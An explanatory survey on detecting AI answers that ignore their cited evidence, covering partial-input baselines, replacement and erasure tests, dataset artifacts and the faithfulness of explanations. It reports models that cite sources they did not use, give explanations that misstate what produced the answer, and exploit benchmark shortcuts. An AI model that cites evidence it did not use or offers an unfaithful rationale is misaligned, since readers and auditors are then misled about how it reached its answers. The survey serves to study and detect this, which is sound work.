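# Detecting AI outputs that ignore the evidence they appear to rely on

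## What it means for an answer to ignore its evidence

AI systems often present an answer with supporting evidence, such as a cited document, an image, a search result or written reasoning. Readers trust the answer partly because the evidence is there. But a system can produce the same answer without using that evidence, relying instead on what it learned in training or on a clue in the wording of the question, and the text may look identical either way. Researchers in language and vision test for this by withholding, removing or replacing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes. Auditors can use the same tests on AI agents.

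A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a search engine or a file reader. *OpenSaC* (2026), a paper on search software for research agents, describes the conventional loop as alternating between reasoning and single actions. The model writes out its reasoning, issues a tool call (a request to run a search or open a page), receives the tool return (the data the tool sends back) and chooses its next step. The agent's trace is the recorded sequence of reasoning, calls, returns and final answer.

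Suppose an analyst asks an agent for the revenue of a large American retailer in the 2024 financial year. The agent searches for the annual filing, opens it and answers "48.2 billion dollars", with a link to the filing. The figure is correct and appears in the filing. But the figure had also appeared many times in the model's training data, so the model could have given it without opening the filing. The trace records only that the agent retrieved the filing and then answered, which is not enough to tell whether the model took the figure from the filing or recalled it from training.

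Such cases are probably common. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large American companies without web access or tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol came within five cents or ten per cent of the true figure for 87 per cent of the results published before its knowledge began to decline, and for 31 per cent of those published after the decline had levelled off. Older models also recall revenue unevenly. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-70B recalled the 2017 revenue of 54 per cent of companies and the 1995 revenue of 6 per cent, and it did better on larger companies. Prior knowledge, meaning what a model can answer from training alone, is therefore strongest for the big, much-discussed companies that people are most likely to ask about.

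### Four properties of an answer

The agent's answer is correct if the retailer took in 48.2 billion dollars. The answer's evidence is whatever part of the input, tool return or written reasoning the agent presents as its basis, here the filing. The evidence supports the answer if the filing, read on its own, justifies the figure, regardless of what the model did. The model used the evidence if the filing causally affected the answer. An explanation, citation or reasoning trace is faithful if it accurately describes what actually produced the answer.

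Small changes to the story make each property hold while the other three fail.

| What the agent does | Correct | Supported | Used | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls 48.2 billion and credits a press release about store openings that contains no revenue figure | yes | no | no | no |
| Recalls a wrong figure, 42.8 billion, and credits a filing that happens to contain the same misprint | no | yes | no | no |
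| Copies the previous year's figure from the next column of the filing and writes that it added up four quarterly reports | no | no | yes | no |
| Leaves the filing unopened, gives a wrong figure and states that it answered from memory | no | no | no | yes |

In the original story, the answer is correct and supported, but it is unclear whether the model used the filing. If it did not, the link to the filing is also unfaithful.

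Researchers use various names for these distinctions. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative when it supports an output and contributive when it influenced the output. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) calls faithfulness "causal" when an answer depends on the reasoning written before it, meaning that the model used that reasoning. For Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a citation is faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their example of what they call post-rationalisation, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a retrieved document that agrees. The output is the same as if the model had taken the answer from the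 document.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) give a real example in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. A model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead. Citations moved in this way for 9 to 15 per cent of cited statements on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions. The experiment shows that citations can follow surface wording, but it does not establish where the model got the name "Heath Ledger", since it may have read the article, remembered the film or both.

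### Use as a causal claim

To claim that a model used its evidence is to claim something about what would have happened otherwise. Write *A*(*E*, *c*) for the answer that the model gives when the evidence is *E* and everything else is *c*: the question, the instructions, the earlier steps of the trace, the model itself and its random choices. Let *E*′ be a changed version of the evidence. The model used the evidence, with respect to that change, if

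*A*(*E*, *c*) ≠ *A*(*E*′, *c*).

In the revenue case, *E* is the filing as published, and *E*′ could be the same filing with every 48.2 billion changed to 51.7 billion. If the agent then answers "51.7 billion", it takes its figure from the filing. If it still answers "48.2 billion", its answer does not depend on the filing, though this may be because the filing and the model's memory were each enough to produce the original answer. When a model picks its words partly at random, the measure of dependence is how much more often it answers "48.2 billion" under *E* than under *E*′.

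The choice of *E*′ determines what an auditor learns. Replacing the filing with a blank page tests whether the filing's presence affected the answer, while changing a single figure tests whether that figure did.

This way of thinking comes from causal inference. *CausaLM* (2020) treats explaining a model as a causal problem, in which a feature of the input is varied and the model's decision is the outcome. It connects this to the do-operator, computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable rather than observing it. In the retailer's case, agents might give more accurate figures when they open a filing, but large companies have both filings that are easy to find and revenues that models have memorized. The accuracy could therefore come entirely from memory, and the only way to tell is to change the filing and see whether the answer changes.

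Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, made this comparison with six open-weight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They took a value, such as a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages supplied to it, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. Depending on the model, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the answers they could classify kept the old value. Prior knowledge made this more likely but did not guarantee it. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, could produce the value without any passages for 220 claims, but it still followed the altered passage in 191 of them. The agent's prior knowledge of the retailer's revenue is therefore a reason to suspect that it ignored the filing, but is far from enough to show that it did.

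They also ran a standard automatic support checker over the same claims, and it did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from answers based on the passages. This result mainly shows that the checker misses altered numbers. The researchers had removed the remembered value from the passages, so a good checker should have detected the mismatch. Their own explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so a support check finds no mismatch. That reasoning is sound for ordinary citations, but not for these altered passages.

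Holding everything else fixed takes care. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the body of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read the old year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When they corrected this, the measured rates fell by roughly half. Omitting the baseline can mislead just as badly. In one variant of their experiment, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited those passages somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90 per cent of the time, but it cited the same passages 100 per cent of the time when nothing was planted, so planting the words did not raise the citation rate.

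*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that assessing whether a citation is faithful requires looking inside the model, because a model can write the same text from a document or from memory. This is right for a single run. But two runs with different filings can produce different answers, and that difference is visible from outside. Comparing the answers does not show how the filing affected them inside the model.

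### What a dataset permits, what a model does, what happened once

A claim that evidence went unused may be about a dataset, a model or a single answer, and people often treat a claim about one as a claim about another. A well-studied example is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. Some datasets for this task contain artifacts, unintended patterns that reveal the label. A model that sees only the hypotheses can do far better than chance on these datasets, so they allow a model to ignore the premise.

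In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model that receives both the premise and the hypothesis ignores the premise. They chose examples that a crude shortcut got right, then rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis alone. On SNLI, the best-known dataset, the model gave the new label in 76 to 90 per cent of cases for five of the six kinds of change, but in only 42 per cent when the label went from "neither" to "true". So this model mostly used the premise, although the dataset had not forced it to. The result does not hold for every model. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that reliance on such shortcuts varies with the task and the data. A model that usually uses the premise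 may also ignore it in some answers. In a second dataset, Srikanth and Rudinger found a small cluster of examples where the model stayed confident in the old label after the edit.

The same confusion can arise with the retailer. A benchmark full of revenue questions about famous companies lets an agent answer without using the filings. An auditor can estimate how often a particular agent does this by altering many filings. But if the rate is one in ten, the analyst still knows only the probability that the 48.2 billion figure from this run came from the filing.

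Testers can investigate these questions in three ways. They can train and test a model on only part of the input, withholding the evidence, to see how well it can do on the dataset without it. This is called a partial-input baseline. They can also delete the evidence from a trained model's input at test time, which is an ablation, or an erasure test if they delete the parts that supposedly mattered. Finally, in a replacement test, they can replace the evidence at test time with a version that implies a different answer and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

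### Why a convincing explanation proves little

An analyst might simply ask the agent where it got the figure. If the agent says it took the total from the consolidated income statement, the analyst can open the filing and confirm that the total is there. This shows only that the filing supports the figure, since the agent could still have got it from somewhere else.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a survey and opinion piece, distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that readers tend to confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need one. Readers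 can only judge whether the explanation matches their own idea of how to do the task. For example, a model's claim that it took a figure from the income statement sounds right because a competent analyst would have done the same.

Explanations can help people make better decisions without reflecting how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with highlighted content words, even though those words were chosen at random.

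A convincing account is a sign that a model used the evidence only if models give such accounts more often when they have used the evidence than when they have not. For citations, at least, the difference is small. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100 per cent of their answers from memory, within a few points of the rate for answers drawn from the passages.

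Jacovi and Goldberg also examined how researchers had been testing faithfulness, and found no agreed definition but three recurring assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations that diverge between near-identical cases are then unfaithful.
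- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. If a tester deletes the parts that an explanation ranks highest and the decision stands, the explanation is in trouble.

Under each assumption, a single bad case is enough to show that an explanation method is not always faithful, but proving that it is would mean covering an enormous range of inputs. Bad cases are bound to exist because an explanation simplifies the process it describes. As a result, the literature had become a series of disproofs by counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was unproductive and called for graded measures of how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs.

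The assumptions also hold less well for language models. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model can respond differently to the same prompt on two runs, change its answer over a missing comma, and still predict a text's sentiment after every word that expressed it is deleted. Some apparent counterexamples may therefore reflect noise or an odd input and have little to do with the explanation.

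Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer a graded measure of the kind that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted. A second model sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question, and predicts how the first model will answer the new one, once with its explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

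(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A score of 0 means the explanation was no help, and 1 means it made every prediction correct. Eighteen models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so their explanations carried information about their behaviour. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predicting models to predict wrongly. One of these came from GPT-5.2, which had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

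## Training a model on only part of the input

Testers cannot tell from a model's own account whether it used the evidence, so they run experiments. The simplest is to train and test a model on the dataset with the evidence removed. If it still gets most answers right, a high score on that dataset is weak proof that any model used the evidence.

Researchers developed much of this method on natural language inference, where each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis and the model chooses one of three labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example whose premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. It comes with three hypotheses:

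- Entailment (the hypothesis must be true): "There are at least three people on a loading dock."
- Neutral (it might be true): "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family."
- Contradiction (it must be false): "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

The premise is the evidence here. The sentence about three people is true of this dock and false of an empty one, so in principle nobody can label it without reading the premise. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe how to check whether that holds in practice:

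1. Choose which part of the input to keep, for instance the hypothesis.
2. Strip everything else from every example, whether it is meant for training or for testing.
3. Train a fresh model on what is left of the training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the stripped test set.

The tester then compares this accuracy with the majority-class rate, the score for always giving the most common label. On SNLI, where the three labels are almost equally common, that rate is 34.3 per cent.

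The third step distinguishes a partial-input baseline from an ablation. A model trained on pairs of sentences might do badly on a hypothesis alone just because that kind of input wasn't in its training data. Training a model on only the hypotheses avoids this problem, so its score is a fairer measure of how well hypotheses alone predict the labels.

### Clues left by the people who wrote the data

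In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues tested a simple classifier that used only the words and pairs of adjacent words in the hypothesis. It labelled 67.0 per cent of the SNLI test set correctly, and 52 to 54 per cent of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts and a majority-class rate of about 35 per cent. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. It scored 69.0 per cent on SNLI and beat the majority-class rate on six of the ten. On one dataset it scored 86.6 per cent, higher than the best published result of 80.6 per cent for a model given both sentences.

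The clues came from the way SNLI was made. Its creators showed paid online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. Someone who has to do this hundreds of times falls into habits, and an easy way to contradict a caption is to negate it. Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word *w* points to a label *l* as

*p*(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*),

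the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label. "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88 per cent of them in contradictions, because a person who is asleep cannot be doing whatever the caption describes. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a purpose, as with the woman providing for her family. For entailments they made the caption vaguer, turning a dog into an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged this, since the sample entailment for a caption about two dogs in a field was "There are animals outdoors", and "outdoors" and "animal" became two of the strongest signs of entailment.

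Each of these hypotheses is a good example on its own. The artifact appears only across thousands of them, so people checking examples one at a time will miss it, but a model trained on the whole set can easily learn it.

Artifacts are also hard to remove once a dataset is built. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word survives only in the other two classes and becomes a clue to those instead. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tried deleting all training examples that contained a phrase strongly tied to one label. In one version this removed 56 per cent of the SNLI training set. One full-input model's accuracy rose from 58.9 to 61.5 per cent on test examples whose phrases pointed to the wrong label, but fell from 84.5 to 80.9 per cent overall.

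### Questions without the image or the passage

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, trained a model on the questions alone. It scored 48.2 per cent on the leading dataset of the time, against 27.4 for always answering "yes" and 60.4 for the best model that also saw the images. Some of this accuracy came from ordinary regularities, such as "tennis" being the right answer to 41 per cent of questions beginning "What sport is". Some also came from the question writers, who could see the image and so tended to ask about things in it. Always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scored 87 per cent.

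To remedy this, Goyal and colleagues looked for a second, similar image that gave each question a different answer. Workers chose from 24 close matches but found no suitable image for 22 per cent of questions. For example, it is hard to find a photo in which the answer to "What color is the banana?" is not yellow. Models trained on the old data did worse on the new pairs. The best one dropped from 60.4 to 54.2 per cent and the question-only model from 48.2 to 41.4. Even after training on the new data, the question-only model scored 43.0 per cent, against 24.0 for always answering "yes", so the pairs weakened the language clues without eliminating them.

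In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) withheld either the passage or the question from reading comprehension models. They replaced the question with a randomly chosen one, or the passage with random words that had the candidate answers scattered among them. This let them keep each model's design unchanged.

On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of artificial short stories with questions, models that saw only the passage scored above 50 per cent. On one task the passage-only model scored 60 per cent, while the model given both the passage and the question scored 39. On a set of children's stories in which the model fills in a missing word, one type of model did slightly better on verbs and prepositions without the story than with it. In these cases the full-input model was evidently making poor use of its input, and its score looked respectable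 only because nobody had published the partial-input score for comparison.

The results were very different for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model scored 79.1 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer when given both the question and the passage, 14.8 with only the passage, and 4.0 with only the question. Kaushik and Lipton concluded that SQuAD was "unusually carefully-designed".

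### Multiple-choice options without the question

Many tests of language models are multiple-choice, so a tester can hide the question and show only the options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reported that language models could often still pick the right option after seeing a few examples in the prompt. They beat the majority-class rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. No one had trained these models on options alone, so this is strictly an ablation rather than a partial-input baseline.

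The difference matters in practice. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, took a small model, Qwen3-4B, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. With only a prompt, it chose correctly from the options 23 per cent of the time. After training on options alone, it managed 41 per cent. Prompting therefore badly underestimated how much the options gave away. The trained model did well on other benchmarks too:

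| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Trained on options alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, version 2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 |

Two of the benchmarks that Chandak and colleagues tested had already been repaired. TruthfulQA cut each question to two options after others showed that picking the odd one out of four worked well. GoldenSwag is a subset of the older benchmark HellaSwag, chosen partly because prompted models did worse on its options alone. The trained model, however, scored 93 per cent on GoldenSwag and 87 per cent on HellaSwag. Chandak and colleagues also suspect that language models make the problem worse when they write the wrong options, as GPT-4 Turbo did for MMLU-Pro.

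Filtering fails in a similar way when a stronger model is tested on the filtered items. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used 11,990 four-option questions from the exam for Ukrainian appeal judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each question, in eight random orders, and discarded any item that it got right five or more times. On the 8,128 remaining items, Haiku scored 20.4 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from chance. But GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 per cent on the same items without the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3 per cent.

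Scores like these need a correction, because models have favourite positions. Let *q*ⱼ be the share of a model's answers that fall on position *j*, and *g*ⱼ the share of items whose correct option is there. A model that pays no attention to what the options say will still score

*q*₁*g*₁ + *q*₂*g*₂ + *q*₃*g*₃ + *q*₄*g*₄.

Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92 per cent of items, and A was correct on 29 per cent. This habit alone would therefore give an accuracy of almost 29 per cent, and the model scored 29.2. Compared with the usual 25 per cent baseline, that score would have looked like a modest ability to spot the right option. For GPT-5.6, the same calculation gives 25.0 per cent, and the model scored 26.5 points higher, a difference that must come from the content.

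Artifacts may not explain all of this excess. One item asks what a child under 14 may legally do, and its options include "minor" and "various" everyday transactions. Only "minor" matches the wording of Ukraine's civil code, so a model that knows the code can pick that option without seeing the question. Ovcharov found no sign that models had memorized the published exam. He also ran the test on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams whose options only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6's score fell to 22.8 per cent because these options contain no law to recognize.

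Models can also infer the hidden question from the answer options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the options and read samples of their written reasoning. GPT-5 scored 55.7 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the reasoning relied on crude cues. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because the engine was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer answered correctly. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. When they guessed the question, their guess matched the real one 83 per cent of the time if they chose the right answer and 9 per cent if they chose a wrong one.

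Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not be faithful, but a tester can independently check whether the question it guesses matches the real one. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, asks a model to guess the missing question and then judges how close the guess is. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest of twelve models reconstructed about 25 per cent of hidden medical questions from their four options. Models that did well at this also scored well on the normal test, though this may be because easy questions are also easier to reconstruct.

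Poliak and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2018. Using only the hypothesis, their model could correctly label "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false. They regarded this as background knowledge rather than a quirk of the data. But both have the same effect on a test of whether a model uses its evidence, because either one lets the model answer correctly without that evidence.

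### Why a low score does not rule out artifacts

Kaushik and Lipton's praise of SQuAD rested on an inference that many people make: the baseline did badly, so the dataset must require all of its input. Feng and colleagues showed why this does not follow by constructing a dataset in which the label is trivial to find but neither half of the input gives it away. They add one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and one to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the pair determines the label:

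| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Suppose the dataset contains only these nine pairs, each equally often. If a model sees only the hypothesis, and the hypothesis contains the word B, the probability of entailment is still 1/3, because the column under B contains each label once. The same is true of every other column and every row, so no hypothesis-only or premise-only model can do better than chance. A model that sees both words can score 100 per cent by memorizing the table, without understanding the sentences.

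Feng and colleagues then looked for the same thing in real data. A classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 88.28 per cent on SNLI with both sentences and 70.10 per cent with only the hypothesis. They gave the hypothesis-only version one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and it rose to 74.6 per cent. The hypothesis-only model had failed on 100 − 70.10 = 29.9 per cent of examples, which researchers call the "hard" ones. The extra noun gained 74.6 − 70.10 = 4.5 points, and 4.5 / 29.9 is about 15 per cent. So one noun was enough to solve 15 per cent of the examples that supposedly required the premise. (This is a net figure, since the new model may also have lost some examples that the old one got right.)

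In one case the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", the noun from the premise was "camera", and the model correctly answered "contradiction". In the captions, children near a camera are usually smiling at it, and the training set paired several such captions with a hypothesis about crying. A person would not accept the word "camera" as grounds for saying that a boy is not crying. But a model that relies on the word does use the premise, in the sense that a different noun could change its answer. A model may therefore pass a test of whether it uses its evidence while using that evidence in a way nobody intended.

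SICK, one of Poliak and colleagues' ten datasets, seems to contain a shortcut that a model trained on only part of the input cannot detect. Their hypothesis-only model scored 56.87 per cent on it, exactly the majority-class rate. But Gururangan and colleagues mention earlier work that found that simple features, including how many words the two sentences share, strongly predict SICK's labels. A hypothesis-only model cannot count shared words because it sees only one of the sentences.

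A low score may also just reflect a weak baseline. Ovcharov's filtered exam looked clean when tested with Haiku but not with GPT-5.6. Chandak and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds for the same reason.

### Why a high score does not show that a model ignores its evidence

Gururangan and colleagues then tested whether the best models of 2018, which saw both sentences, were exploiting the artifacts. They classed test examples as easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got them right and hard otherwise. The strongest model scored 93.4 per cent on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts".

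The gap suggests that artifacts helped. But the clues that the classifier learned point to a wrong label on every hard example, by definition, so a model that relied on those clues alone would get nearly all of the hard examples wrong. This model got most of them right. Better models narrowed the gap with the same training data. Liu and colleagues later measured 82.7 per cent accuracy on the same hard set with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

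Comparing a model trained on the full input with one trained on only part of it can provide some evidence that the full model uses the rest. Srikanth and Rudinger (whose rewritten premises are described in the opening section) trained RoBERTa on SNLI and got 91 per cent accuracy with both sentences and 70 per cent with the hypothesis alone. If 70 per cent is the most that anyone can get from hypotheses, the full model's answers must have depended on the premise in at least 21 per cent of examples. The true minimum may be lower, because a better baseline might score above 70 per cent. The difference between the scores also doesn't show whether the model used the premise in the remaining examples.

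Srikanth and Rudinger set out to test those remaining examples. They took 600 examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and that were therefore likely to contain artifacts, and edited the context of each. In one SNLI example, a little girl walks her ox through a green field in the premise and rides it in a desert in the hypothesis. In the edited premise, she is on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment. One author made the edits, and the other labelled the results without knowing the intended answer.

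Half of the examples came from SNLI, with 50 for each of the six possible changes of label. RoBERTa usually predicted the new label after these edits. Its one weak result was on changes from neutral to entailment, where it did so in 21 of 50 examples (42 per cent). The other half came from a dataset in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For instance, learning that a man in a restaurant is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. RoBERTa predicted the new label in about 75 per cent of the examples from this dataset.

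Word-counting models trained on the same data, which were also given the full input, gave the new label in only 16 per cent of the SNLI cases and 24.3 per cent of those from the second dataset. The second dataset has only two labels, so the word-counting model must have kept its old answer in the other 76 per cent or so of cases, compared with about 25 per cent for RoBERTa. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the word-counting models, because Srikanth and Rudinger had picked many of the examples because those models got them right. Still, the two kinds of model learned from the same artifact-ridden data and treated the context very differently. A baseline score for the dataset could not have predicted this difference, because it measures what a model could do without the evidence, not what a particular model does when given it.

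Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, applied the same idea to multiple-choice tests. They searched six sets of commonsense questions for pairs in which the right answer to each question was a plausible wrong answer to the other. For example, two questions might share the options "the sun" and "the rain" but have different correct answers. A model that ignores the question will give the same answer to both and get one wrong, so it can score no better than chance. On 820 such questions, twelve language models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 (1 is an identical order).

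Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the twelve models got its rank mainly by reading the options. This is a reasonable claim about ranks, but it would also hold if all the models relied on the options to a similar degree, because they would then lose accuracy together and stay in the same order.

The closest equivalent of an options-only test for the analyst's agent is to ask the model for each company's revenue without giving it the filing or any tools. If the model fails without the filing and reliably succeeds with it, the success depends on the filing. If it succeeds without the filing, the test doesn't show whether the agent used the filing when it had it.

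## Erasing words, image regions or cited documents

In an erasure test, the tester deletes the part of the input that supposedly mattered to a trained model's answer and checks whether the answer changes or the model becomes much less confident in it. The result concerns that one model and answer, whereas a partial-input baseline describes a dataset.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores that later work treats as standard. They call the supposedly important part of the input the rationale. It could be a phrase that an explanation method highlights or a sentence that the model itself quotes. Both scores compare the probability that the model gives its original answer before and after a deletion:

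comprehensiveness = *p*(answer | full input) − *p*(answer | input without the rationale)

sufficiency = *p*(answer | full input) − *p*(answer | rationale only)

Suppose a model reads the film review "The middle drags, but the two leads are a joy to watch" and classifies it as positive with probability 0.92. An explanation method highlights "a joy to watch". Deleting that phrase lowers the probability to 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37. Keeping only that phrase gives a probability of 0.88, so sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04.

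The names are confusing, because a good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score but a low sufficiency score. Both scores measure lost confidence. The model should lose a lot when the rationale goes and very little when everything else goes. With the starting probability still at 0.92, there are four possible patterns:

| Phrase deleted | Only the phrase | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Likely reading |
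|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.04 | The model needed the phrase, and the phrase was enough |
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.40 | The model needed the phrase but combined it with other words |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.04 | The phrase was enough, but the model could do without it |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.40 | The model relied on something else |

If a phrase alone is enough for the model to predict "positive", but removing it from the review doesn't change the prediction, the phrase may be redundant because another part of the review carries the same message. Or the model may call almost any text positive. A tester can check for the second case by running the model on an empty review. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.85 there, then 0.88 for the phrase alone is very little evidence that the phrase affected the prediction.

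### How much to delete

Most explanation methods give every word an importance score instead of picking out a phrase, so the tester has to decide how many of the highest-scoring words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues first used the average length of the rationales that people had marked in each dataset. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) note in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that this is hard without human markings and prevents scores from being compared across datasets.

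The alternative in *ERASER* is to delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the results. If the probability drops by 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.37 and 0.53, the total is 1.20. The formula divides this total by six because it also counts the starting point, where no words are deleted and the drop is zero. The averaged comprehensiveness is therefore 0.20.

A score of 0.20 is hard to judge on its own, since deleting any words at all may lower a model's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also ranked the words at random and deleted them in that order. They compared this with three ways of ranking words. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that govern how strongly it draws on each word. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each word. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the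 results. The averaged comprehensiveness scores on three of the datasets were:

| Ranking | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Film reviews | Fact-checking (FEVER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.437 | 0.187 | 0.212 |
| Gradients | 0.180 | 0.142 | 0.059 |
| Attention | 0.105 | 0.129 | 0.037 |
| Random | 0.081 | 0.058 | 0.034 |

On the fact-checking data, deleting the words with the most attention did almost no more damage than deleting random words. On a set of long medical articles, the attention ranking matched human-marked evidence far better than a random ranking did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet deleting the passages it ranked highest made essentially no difference to the model (comprehensiveness was −0.002, against −0.001 for random deletion). Attention therefore gave a plausible explanation but not a faithful one, although the model was also poor at this task, so its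 answers may not have depended much on any particular passage.

LIME's lead also needs some caution, because LIME builds its scores by altering the input and watching the output, which is close to what the test then does. Zaman and Belinkov used a test without deletion, in which they gave a multilingual model the same sentence pair in English and in another language and checked whether an explanation method gave matching words similar scores. LIME came near the bottom, with an average correlation of 0.04 to 0.07. The best method, a variant of gradients, reached 0.72, but it scored only 0.06 to 0.08 when they combined its numbers for each word differently.

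The translation test avoids feeding the model sentences with words erased, but a method that always highlighted the subject of the sentence would do well on it regardless of how the model worked. Neither test directly measures faithfulness, and a method that outperforms others on one can do much worse than them on the other.

Two other measures don't require choosing a threshold. To compute a leave-one-out score, the tester deletes one word at a time, restoring it before deleting the next, and records how far the probability falls. In the film review, deleting "joy" might lower the probability of "positive" by 0.20, while deleting "drags" might raise it by 0.05. This takes one run of the model per word, so long documents require a lot of computation.

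The other measure is the decision flip. The tester deletes words in order of importance and counts how many must go before the model changes its answer. This is useful when a system reveals its answers but not its probabilities, though it is much cruder. In the film review, the probability fell from near certainty (0.92) to close to even odds (0.55) without a flip.

Deletion tests can also reject a correct explanation. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) imagine two sentences that differ only in their last word, which is "good" in one and "bad" in the other. A model correctly labels them positive and negative, and an explanation method correctly highlights the last word in each. Deleting that word leaves two identical texts. If the model labels the remaining text positive, the label changes for the "bad" sentence but not for the "good" one, so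 the test wrongly rejects the explanation for "good".

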